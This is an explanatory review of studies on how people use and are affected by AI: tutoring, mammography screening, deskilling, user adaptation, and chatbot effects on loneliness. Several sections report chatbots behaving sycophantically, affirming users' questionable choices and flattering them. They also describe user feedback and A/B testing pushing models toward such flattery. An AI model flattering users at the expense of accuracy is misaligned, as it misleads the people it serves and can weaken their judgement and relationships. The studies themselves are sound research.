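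*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises, together with its AI tutor. Students seldom used the tutor, and the gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without it. A trial of this kind measures the effect of offering a tool, whether or not people use it. If one student in ten used the tutor and gained 0.3 standard deviations from it, the average gain from offering it would be only 0.03. A school deciding whether to pay for the tutor needs to know this average effect, but it shows little about how well the tutor teaches the students who use it.

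Access to an AI tutor seems to have lowered grades at a US university. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) compared sections of the same course across 30 instructors and found that final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with access. An average student with access would do better than only about 36% of those without it. One possible reason is that students let the tutor do work they needed to practise.

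A benchmark that checks whether a tutor's explanations are correct and suit a student's age can't predict that students in Tennessee would hardly open the tutor, or that students at a university would end up with lower grades. The trials differ in country, age, software and type of outcome, so they don't show why one tutor helped and another did not. The tutor in Sierra Leone may have helped because teachers made sure that students used it and used it well. Testing this would require a trial in which teachers lead the sessions in some classes, while other classes use the same tutor without a teacher.

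### Screening for breast cancer

The largest of these field trials took place in Sweden, where about 106,000 women had mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's images without AI. In the other group, software estimated each woman's risk of cancer, and one radiologist read most examinations while two read the riskiest. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

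In a trial of mammography screening, radiologists using AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the control group, and raised no more false alarms (Gommers et al., 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Interim results had also shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to ecancer.

The percentage of cancers caught is the number found at screening divided by the total found before the next screening. It can rise without benefiting anyone if a program finds extra tumours that grow too slowly ever to cause trouble. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, the ones diagnosed between two screenings, which include tumours that the radiologists missed and fast-growing ones that appeared later. These were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically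 significant. The trial is thus stronger evidence that AI finds more cancers with less work than that it prevents dangerous ones from being missed.

The trial changed how a clinic works and followed the women afterwards. This let researchers see which women radiologists call back after seeing the software's marks, and whether one reader is enough for low-risk images. Testing the software alone on stored mammograms wouldn't have answered either question. The trial shows augmentation on a larger scale than any laboratory study, but it doesn't test for complementarity, because the software never made the final decision alone.

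### When the AI is far stronger than the person

If AI keeps improving, the model's own score might become a better guide than any study with people. Margondai and colleagues report that on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, experts scored 65% in late 2023 and the best model 39%, but models passed the experts within about a year. Another reason to leave people out is that, in the 2024 meta-analysis, human-AI combinations fell furthest below the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

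Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose an AI is right in 95 of 100 cases and a person in 60, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only the person is right in 3 cases, and only the AI is right in 38. Even if the person never gives up a right answer, they must accept the AI's answer in at least 36 of those 38 cases to do better than the AI alone. Few people in the experiments on reliance accepted correct answers nearly that often. For a task like this, a study of people using the AI would mostly measure how often they replace its right answers with wrong ones.

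The argument works well when someone can give the AI the whole task and use its output unchanged, as with sorting photographs or translating a product catalogue. But it depends on the AI getting the same input as in the test. Patients and ChatBench users often left out facts that the model needed, and a model can score higher on complete questions and still lack those facts. The developers' tasks had a similar gap between a model's answer and finished work. Where the law or professional rules require a person to decide, a hospital, for example, needs to know how the doctor performs with the AI, even if the AI would do better alone.

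Model-alone scores may still reduce how often researchers need to run human trials. These trials take months and new models appear faster, so Vaccaro, Song and colleagues suggest using past trials to work out how uplift changes with benchmark scores. Researchers could then estimate a new model's uplift from its scores and repeat the human trial only when the estimate is worrying or as an occasional check. These estimates may be imprecise, since in ChatBench a formula that combined the model's accuracy with people's own accuracy only roughly predicted which questions people would get right with AI. They could also fail when a new model changes how people work, as AI agents did for METR's developers.

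Tutoring is the clearest case in which a model can be better than its user at a task without necessarily helping them. If a model solves every problem in a school maths book, its score would be an excellent guide for anyone who only wanted the answers. But students have to sit the exam alone, and the score doesn't measure how much they learn from using the model.

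## How users' habits and skills change with use

Students who let a chatbot solve their maths problems for a term may use it differently by the end and may have become worse at maths. *User adaptation* is a change in a user's habits, skills, expectations or preferences through repeated use. Most studies are too short to detect it. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works on people and AI working together, and only 11 covered more than one episode.

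### From first attempts to habit

Users often adapt in roughly four steps. An accountant who starts using a chatbot to summarise contracts might first explore, trying it on different documents and asking questions she already knows the answers to. After a few weeks she has a working picture of what it can do, which researchers call a *mental model*. She knows, for instance, that it gets payment dates right but misses references from one clause to another. Her use then becomes routine, and she checks only the cross-references. Finally, after months without finding a mistake, she may stop checking at all, in which case she won't notice if the chatbot gets worse.

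Checking can also decline within a single working session. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer, and for a long time it asked permission for each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. In a separate test with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected it about 17% of the time early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. Real users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, so they had not stopped reviewing its work altogether.

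### The novelty effect

People also behave differently with a tool because it is new. They may be curious, try harder than usual and forgive its mistakes, and this *novelty effect* fades as they get used to it. In a 1983 review of research on teaching with media, the education researcher Richard Clark pointed to studies of computer-based lessons in secondary schools. The average benefit fell from 0.56 standard deviations in studies of up to four weeks to 0.30 in studies of five to eight weeks and 0.20 in longer ones. This decline is consistent with a novelty effect, though the studies may have differed in other ways.

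A single session can also make a tool look worse than it is, because people are still learning to use it, as participants in the HALIE quizzes were. Novelty and inexperience push first-session results in opposite directions, and nobody can tell from that session alone which effect is stronger.

Other effects take too long to appear in one session. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compare them to the effect of satellite navigation, which research has found can weaken people's sense of direction. One drive wouldn't reveal that. They argue for more longitudinal studies, which measure the same people several times over weeks or longer.

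### When an update makes a practised user worse

Companies keep changing their systems, so a user's mental model of a system can become outdated. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to hospital. The AI is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may now make wrong decisions about them.

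Bansal and colleagues measure this risk with a *compatibility score*:

compatibility = cases both models get right / cases the old model got right

Suppose the old model is right in 80 of 100 cases and the new one in 90, but the new one gets 8 of those 80 wrong. Both models are right in 72 cases, so the score is 72 / 80 = 0.9. A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors.

Even at 0.9, the update could make a skilled user less accurate. A doctor might know exactly which 20 cases the old model gets wrong, handle those herself without mistakes, and accept its answer in the other 80. She would get all 100 right. If she keeps the same habits after the update, she accepts the 8 new errors and gets only 92 right. The new model's improvements don't help her, because they are all in cases she already handled herself. A doctor who always accepted the model's answer would go from 80 right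 to 90.

Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with a game in which online workers judged whether each of 150 objects was defective. For each object, they could accept the verdict of an AI called Marvin, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or they could be given the correct answer and earn nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every verdict would have earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects it got wrong, such as blue squares.

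Halfway through, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Workers did better if the update only removed errors. If it also introduced new ones, they did worse than workers whose Marvin was not updated, because they had to learn its weaknesses again.

Ordinary training does little to prevent such updates. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 past cases and then on 5,000. The larger dataset improved every model, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. They propose adding a training penalty for errors on cases that the old model got right. In their tests, this raised compatibility at first with little loss of accuracy, but very high compatibility reduced accuracy more.

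The score works best for systems that give right or wrong answers. A chatbot can also change its tone or how readily it agrees, and neither change would count as an error. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) describes ChatGPT users on Reddit who compared releases on such traits. One complained that the April version had been objective but that versions after May agreed with everything.

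### What usage logs show about experienced users

AI companies can use their usage records to study adaptation on a much larger scale. Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The gap was about 3 points for the same kind of task, and 4 points after Anthropic also accounted for differences such as country and choice of model. Experienced users were also more likely to work through several drafts with Claude and less likely to hand over a whole task.

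Experienced users' higher success rate could mean that people get better with practice, but Anthropic acknowledges that early users may have been different from the start and that people who got poor results may have left. In a hypothetical group of 100 people who join on the same day, half succeed in 60% of their conversations, half succeed in 80%, and nobody improves. The average is 70%. If half of the less successful group quits, the average among those who remain rises to about 73%. The measured success rate also relies on Claude's own judgment of whether each conversation succeeded.

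People seem to supervise coding agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to new users checking each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

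That is plausible, but the logs don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments. A user who approves every action has less reason to interrupt, so the change in settings may account for some of the increase. The figures describe the product before August 2026, when the automatic check began to replace manual approval as the default for most individual and team plans.

Users' knowledge of the subject may matter more than their knowledge of the tool. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to rate how well the user seemed to understand the task in each of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Novices achieved success verified by hard evidence, such as code that passed its tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for users at intermediate level and above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code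 19% of the time, compared with 5 to 7% for the others.

The compared sessions involved similar kinds of work, but the ratings of expertise and success come from the same transcripts, so users may look more expert when a session goes smoothly. If the pattern is real, people who use AI to avoid learning a subject may end up getting less from the AI.

### Skills that fade or never form

To test whether AI use harms a skill, researchers have to measure what people can do without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half had access to a GPT-4o-based assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

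The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the control group's score, though press reports described it as 17%. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Those who had it write everything finished fastest, in about 20 minutes, and scored 39%. Others had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it. They took 24 minutes and scored 86%. People who only asked about concepts scored 65%. But participants chose their own approach, so more motivated learners may have asked more questions and would have scored well anyway. The 26 participants were also split among six approaches, so each average comes from only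 a handful of people.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a larger experiment, which compared two chatbot designs among nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practising maths in class. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than a control group without AI, but 17% worse on the exam that followed, which everyone took without AI. Another group used a version that gave hints written with teachers' input and did not reveal the answers. They did 127% better in practice and about as well as the control group in the exam, so the hints prevented most of the harm but didn't improve exam results.

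Part of the effect may come from reduced effort rather than lost knowledge. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 168 people answered reading questions. Some had AI help until the last three questions, where they solved 76%, compared with 89% for the control group, and skipped more. One session is very unlikely to have weakened their reading skills. They may have become used to help or been annoyed at losing it, which could wear off by the next day.

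People may also lose skills they already have. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four centres in Poland that had introduced software to help doctors find growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Across 1,443 examinations done without the software, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it arrived and 22.4% in the three months after. A drop of 6 percentage points within a few months is surprising because these doctors were experienced.

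The study was observational, however. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, and the patients or the workload may have changed over the same months. Its results justify a randomized trial but don't establish that AI caused the decline.

Observational data can also link the same habit to both better and worse outcomes. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examined the practice records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website, from 2018 to 2025 for signs of how they used AI. Among ordinary users, one pattern of practice was associated with slower improvement. But among newer users who reached an elite contest where AI is banned, those who shifted further towards that pattern did better without AI. The study's explanation is that qualifying for the contest filters out people who use AI instead of practising and keeps those who use it to practise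 more.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that nobody has yet shown that AI is eroding skills across whole populations, and explains why this is hard to study. Experiments can measure learning, but they are small and short. Shen and Tamkin, for example, gave their quiz minutes after the task, so their experiment doesn't show what people remember a month later. Companies' logs cover millions of people but record only what they do with AI. A programmer whose sessions keep succeeding would look the same in the logs whether they were learning quickly or forgetting everything.

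Some lost skills may not matter. Few people mind that calculators have made them slower at long division, and a doctor who always has the software may never need to find growths unaided. This objection is weaker when people need the skill to check the AI. Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested skills that people need to supervise AI, such as reading code and finding faults, and left out code writing. The groups differed most on finding faults, which a programmer has to do when the assistant's code fails.

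### Asking chatbots to decide

Habits can also change in areas where nobody can measure skill, such as deciding whether to leave a partner or a job. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studies how often people ask chatbots to settle personal questions for them. It calls a request "oracular" if it asks the chatbot for an interpretation, a judgement, a decision or a finished personal message. "Should I quit my job?" is oracular, while "What should I consider before quitting?" is not, because it leaves the decision to the user.

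Cheng and colleagues used a language model to label about 68,000 prompts from two public collections, as well as 140,834 messages that 52 people donated from their chat histories. The model agreed with human labellers about as well as they agreed with each other. In the larger public collection, which covers April 2023 to May 2024, the share of personal questions that were oracular did not change significantly.

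In the donated histories, which run to August 2026, the odds that a personal question from the same person was oracular rose by a factor of 1.4 a year. At that rate, someone who started with half of these questions oracular would reach about 58% a year later. People asked the chatbot to choose for them more often and to lay out options less often. However, oracular requests did not grow significantly as a share of all messages, partly because people asked the chatbot to write fewer personal messages for them.

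Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named the kind of request they made most often, and donors tended to underestimate how often they made oracular requests. After seeing an analysis of their histories, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, and 19 said they intended to make fewer oracular requests. Cheng and colleagues did not check whether those 19 later made fewer.

The 52 donors were regular users who already brought personal matters to chatbots, so they don't represent users in general. The study also measures how people ask for advice, not whether they go on to rely on it. Someone who types "Should I quit my job?" may just want to see how they feel about the reply, as people sometimes do when they toss a coin.

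### Working around flattery

Users also adapt to a model's faults once they notice them. A familiar one is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Noshin and colleagues studied how people detect and respond to it by closely reading a selection of the 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments they collected from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written between July and December 2025.

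Some users ran small experiments. One tested ChatGPT with deliberately weak business ideas and found that it supported all of them. Others pretended to be someone else, asked several chatbots the same question, or noticed that rewording a question reversed the answer.

The most common remedy was to change the instructions, such as by telling the model to challenge faulty reasoning. Some users asked questions that did not hint at the answer they expected. One suggested asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas, rather than mentioning that you felt ill after eating one and asking whether they cause allergies. That avoids leading the model but omits the symptom, which a doctor would want to know about. Other people learned to skip over the compliments, moved to another chatbot, or stopped discussing personal matters with AI.

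Not everyone wanted less flattery, and some people said the model's encouragement had helped them through a crisis. Noshin and colleagues estimate from word counts that positive and negative comments were about equally common, making up roughly 10% and 9% of the discussion. People who post about sycophancy have already noticed it, so the study can't show how many users never do. Users have much more trouble spotting praise for a bad idea when they believe in the idea than when they planted it as a test.

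The study did not test whether the workarounds improve anyone's decisions. A more critical chatbot may not make people more independent. Cheng and colleagues also analysed a three-week experiment that randomly assigned 1,015 people a chatbot that affirmed them, one that challenged them, or a balanced one. Oracular requests, in which people ask the chatbot to judge and decide for them, made up about the same share of messages to the affirming chatbot (5.4%) and the challenging one (5.5%), and a slightly smaller share of messages to the balanced one (4.4%).

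## What weeks of use do to feelings and relationships

Experiments that last for weeks can also test whether chatbots make people lonelier, and whether they change how people get on with friends and family. In the first large one, a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the results in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*.

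### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Participants had to chat for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to type, to talk to a neutral, professional voice, or to talk to a more engaging one. They also randomly assigned the topic. Some people got a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, some got a practical one, such as learning to budget, and the rest could discuss anything. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and *problematic use*, meaning use that people find hard to control and that interferes with the rest of their lives.

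Neither the type of chatbot nor the subject of conversation had a significant effect on any of these outcomes. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) had earlier reported in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* that voice users ended up less lonely and less dependent than text users, after adjusting for how long people had chatted. But participants chose how long to chat after the researchers had put them into groups, so this adjustment can mean comparing people who weren't alike to begin with.

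Across all the groups, people were less lonely after four weeks but also had less contact with others. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused either change.

The clearest pattern was that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes. The daily minimum added up to 140 minutes over the month, and most participants stayed close to that, but a few went far beyond it. Total use had a correlation of −0.217 with the change in participants' contact with other people, so differences in use account for about 5% of the variation in that change. Having little social contact could also lead people to use the chatbot more, since participants who had little at the start went on to use it slightly more.

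Phang and colleagues also studied people who used ChatGPT without an assigned task. They used automatic classifiers, so that no employee had to read the conversations, to search more than 3 million of them for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the model using a pet name. For most of the roughly 6,000 very heavy users of voice mode, any given cue appeared in fewer than 1% of conversations. An average over all users would hide the small group at the top, since the cues were common in the top tenth and, for a few people, appeared in more than half of their conversations.

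The logs alone would have been misleading about the effect of voice. In ordinary use, most of the cues appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in typed ones. But when the trial assigned people to voice or text, there was no clear sign that voice made conversations more emotional. The difference in ordinary use is probably because people who want an emotional conversation choose to speak.

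The team also received 4,076 replies to a pop-up survey in ChatGPT. Only a minority of respondents considered ChatGPT a friend, and their conversations contained more emotional cues. This is some evidence that the classifiers measured something real, although people who answer a pop-up may differ from those who close it.

### Three weeks of affirmation

The ChatGPT trial varied the chatbot's voice and manner but not how readily it agreed with people. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of that agreement. The researchers recruited 1,400 US adults who matched the census by age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed data from 1,364. A quarter got a sycophantic chatbot that affirmed their views, a quarter a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides, a quarter a challenging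 one that questioned their reasoning, and a quarter no chatbot. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o and kept no memory between sessions.

Participants had 12 conversations with a chatbot over three weeks. The topics were questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical support could do the most harm there.

After their sessions, people who used the sycophantic chatbot reported feeling more understood, being in a better mood and finding the conversations more helpful than people who used the other two. They still preferred friends and family for personal advice, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale than people who used the neutral chatbot (effect size 0.19). They were also less satisfied with their social lives away from the chatbot, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 (effect size 0.20). They did not spend significantly less time with other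 people.

The satisfaction result has attracted the most attention, but it is weaker than the advice result. Ibrahim and colleagues had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, separate from their four main outcomes. Of those four, only the preference for advice differed significantly between the sycophantic and neutral groups. The study found no clear effect on how well people felt others understood them, their willingness to accept that they might be wrong, or how favourably they compared themselves with the average person.

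The trial also does not show that a sycophantic chatbot is worse for people's social lives than no chatbot. The weekly surveys measured satisfaction, but the group without a chatbot filled in surveys only at the start and the end.

### Choosing AI for emotional support

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked whether talking to an AI about feelings makes people want to do it again. In two experiments, 944 people recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with a chatbot or with another participant. The researchers then assigned partners at random, regardless of preference, for a five-minute text chat. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

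Shi and colleagues conclude that contact with AI draws people towards it, but in their study, talking to a stranger seems to have shifted preferences more than talking to a chatbot did, and the shift was away from AI. About 68% of the people assigned to the AI had already wanted one, and their preference barely changed. Among those assigned to a person, the share who wanted an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. The two questions differed slightly, since the second was about a future experience.

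A likely reason is that people had expected strangers to judge them. Fear of judgement was one of the two strongest predictors of choosing the AI, and people who talked to a human found their partner much less judgemental than they had expected. They did not find their partner more supportive than expected, and those who had wanted a human found theirs less supportive than expected.

The same paper reports a month-long study with OpenAI in which daily conversations did shift preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal. The participants were the same 981 people as in the four-week ChatGPT trial, so this is a further result from one experiment rather than independent confirmation. The subject of conversation had no significant effect on loneliness in that trial, but it seems to have affected whom people wanted to talk to.

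In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot has stronger effects when it has information about its user. The 992 participants each had a 15- to 20-minute conversation about relationships on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another received a profile of the user based on a long questionnaire, and a third received no information about the user.

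Repeated conversations affected how close people felt to the chatbot, and how useful and competent they found it, more than personalisation did. What people disclosed and how they received advice did differ between versions. Seeking advice from the chatbot could also affect how willing people said they were to seek it from humans. As in the ChatGPT trial, every group used a chatbot, so a change over the five days might partly come from answering the same questions every evening. Five days is very short for a relationship to develop. The researchers planned the study to detect effects of 0.3 or more, so it could easily have missed effects of the size Ibrahim and colleagues found.

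### Two weeks without AI

Most people use chatbots for work and information rather than company, and many have done so for years, so it is hard to find a comparison group of new users. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead had existing users stop temporarily. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, 84.4% of whom said they used it most often for productivity. They randomly assigned 306 to avoid AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to avoid them for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

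Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The reported statistics imply a plausible range of about 0.01 to 0.19, so the effect could be close to zero. With an effect of 0.10, the average person in the two-week group would be less lonely than about 54% of the one-day group, instead of 50%. The two-week group also reported more contact with people in person (0.18) and more social support (0.10). Mood, general wellbeing and working hours did not change significantly.

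In their written answers, 41.5% of the two-week group described better social interactions, 42.3% noticed little or no change, and 8.8% described worse or mixed ones. Only 7.7% mentioned turning to people instead of ChatGPT, such as asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. But their answers suggest how a chatbot could reduce contact with other people even when nobody uses it for company, because practical questions also give people a reason to talk to each other.

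Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16, with a plausible range of about 0.03 to 0.30. That range includes the earlier figure, so the effect had not necessarily grown. It also may not have outlasted the break from AI, since people in the two-week group said they were still using AI less than the others.

The effect was larger among people with older ChatGPT accounts but did not vary with how much time they spent on ChatGPT each day. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time. If so, studies of new users would underestimate its effects. But, as with Anthropic's usage records, early users may have differed from later ones to begin with.

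### Problematic use a year later

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) surveyed 114 adults in August 2025 who had described their reasons for using AI a year earlier. People who had given a social reason, such as relieving loneliness, or had wanted to escape stress or problems scored about half a point higher than others on a five-point scale of problematic use. Stronger motives of every kind, including practical ones, predicted higher scores. Using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for more of this link than frequency of use did.

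People gave their motives a year before the survey that measured problematic use, so the motives might help identify people at risk, but they can't be shown to have caused the problem. Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only once, so some people may already have had trouble controlling their use in 2024, and that could have shaped the reasons they gave. The survey also measured emotional use and problematic use at the same time, so it's unclear which came first, and an unhappy year could have increased both.

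One part of the study allows a causal comparison. The participants came from an earlier experiment that had assigned some of them to use AI for social and emotional conversations every day for five weeks, while the others carried on as usual. A year later, the two groups did not differ significantly in problematic use or loneliness. With only 69 and 45 people remaining in the groups, the comparison could have missed even a moderate effect. The study also provides little evidence about severe problems, because only seven people scored above the middle of the scale.

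### When good conversations have worse outcomes

In the three-week trial, people preferred talking to the sycophantic chatbot but were less satisfied with their social lives. Ratings of single conversations therefore can't replace measures of later wellbeing.

A chatbot can raise people's expectations of others. In an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, then imagined raising it with someone close to them. Those who had talked to the sycophantic one expected to need more effort to make that person understand (an effect size of 0.18). A friend has to hear the background, may disagree, and may want to talk about their own day, which may seem like harder work to someone used to instant agreement.

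The three-week trial gives this idea some support. People who used the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot. For those who used the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in social satisfaction. The evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbots but not how understood people felt.

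A rating also leaves out whatever the conversation replaced. A man who discusses his job with a chatbot instead of calling his brother may honestly give it six out of seven, but his rating doesn't account for the call he didn't make. The written answers in the deactivation experiment are consistent with chatbots replacing time with people. The results of the three-week trial are not, because people with the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with others as people with the neutral one. Chatbots may affect how much company people have in the first study and how they experience it in the second.

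Bad advice can also take time to do damage. People who used the sycophantic chatbot reported stronger intentions to follow its advice, which was more self-centred than the other chatbots' advice. Someone who ends a friendship with its encouragement might feel relieved that evening and regret it months later, which a three-week study would be too short to detect.

Many people would still choose the chatbot that affirms them. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that it gave better advice. A company that trains its models on such preferences could make them more sycophantic without intending to.

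The benefits in these studies were mostly immediate. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, people who had discussed a problem with the sycophantic chatbot rated its emotional support 0.54 standard deviations higher than others rated the neutral one's. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, people who wanted to talk to an AI and got one enjoyed the chat more than those who were given a human stranger. That could matter to someone who is ashamed of a problem or has nobody to call at night. Suh and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI companions temporarily reduced loneliness, and evidence that chatbots designed for mental health care reduced depression and distress, though their long-term effects are uncertain. These findings don't necessarily conflict with the deactivation experiment, because a chatbot could relieve loneliness for an evening and still make it slightly worse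 over a year.

### Dropout, payment and assigned tasks

All the average effects are small. A difference of 0.19 points in social satisfaction would be hard for anyone to notice in their own life. Ibrahim and colleagues reply that small effects can add up across hundreds of millions of users. That is true if the effects are real and last, but flaws in a study also produce small effects more easily than large ones.

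Dropout is one such flaw, and it varied widely:

| Study | Length | Share who stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Four-week ChatGPT trial | 28 days | 39% |
| Sycophancy trial | 3 weeks | 84% with a chatbot, 90% without |
| Deactivation experiment | 2 weeks | 86% of the two-week group, 74% of the one-day group |
| Problematic-use survey | 1 year | 77% |
| Survey of Character.AI users | about 1 year | 37% |

The last row refers to *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and linked sustained companionship to lower wellbeing. Of the 1,182 people in the first survey, 439 answered the second. The analysis includes a statistical correction for this, but any such correction relies on assumptions about the people who left. In Suh and colleagues' study, 74% of those who didn't return had reported a mental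 health condition, compared with 47% of those who returned, so the follow-up lost many of the people who were most important to study.

In the deactivation experiment, the difference in dropout between the two groups matters more than the total. About a quarter of the one-day group left. If they were 0.4 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed, the full group would have been about 0.1 standard deviations less lonely than it appeared. That would cancel the main result if the dropouts from the two-week group resembled the people who stayed. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they gave more weight to participants who resembled the dropouts, which makes such a bias less likely, but weighting can only adjust for differences they measured.

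Payment probably contributed to the uneven dropout. The bonus was $80 for avoiding AI for two weeks and $5.71 for avoiding it for one day. The larger bonus may also have made people more willing to report that the break had helped them.

The main outcomes all come from questionnaires, which are reasonable for measuring loneliness, since nobody else can observe it, but less so for behaviour. Two weeks after the deactivation experiment, the people who had given up AI for longer said they were spending much less time on it than the others, but there was no significant difference among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records. The records cover fewer people and only one service, but the mismatch is a reason for caution about the self-reported increase in social contact. Participants in this experiment also knew how long they had given up AI and could guess what the researchers hoped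 to find. In the sycophancy trial, participants didn't know which kind of chatbot they had, so their expectations are less likely to explain the results.

Assigned tasks are another problem, because someone paid $100 to discuss a treasured memory with a chatbot may not become attached in the way that someone who seeks one out does. Phang and colleagues think that assigning tasks and voices weakened the emotional effects in their trial. Ibrahim and colleagues could have strengthened the effects in theirs by choosing topics where flattery was most likely to matter. In the ChatGPT trial, the worst outcomes were among people who chose to use the chatbot more, but the researchers did not randomise how much people used it.

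The deactivation experiment avoids this problem better than the others because it interrupted habits people had formed on their own. But it included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. People too attached to AI to accept that offer may be the ones whose relationships it affects most.

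## How user feedback changes a model

Many people prefer a chatbot that affirms them, and AI companies use people's preferences to train and select their models. One person's reactions can therefore change how a model later responds to everyone else. The size of the effect depends on how the company turns reactions into a training signal and on how the model behaved beforehand.

### Ratings, tests and stored conversations

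ChatGPT users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply. OpenAI confirmed in its April 2025 statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it uses these clicks to train its models. The app also sometimes shows two replies side by side and asks which one the user prefers.

User reactions also influence which models OpenAI releases. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to some users, leaves the others with the old one, and compares the two groups. OpenAI looks at ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns in these tests, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The Decoder, citing New York Times reporting, describes daily and weekly return rates as key measures of ChatGPT's success.

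A company can shape a model by releasing only the updates that raise such figures, even if it never uses the figures in training. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* compares this to reinforcement learning, in which training makes a model's highly rated replies more likely. However, A/B tests shape a model much less precisely. Each test evaluates a whole update, and OpenAI made only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, while reinforcement learning scores huge numbers of individual replies.

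Companies also keep conversations as data. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists information that users provide or generate among the model's training data, and its safety report *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) does the same for newer models. OpenAI also builds tests from conversations, including some that users flagged for factual errors. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would train on chats from consumer accounts whose owners allow it.

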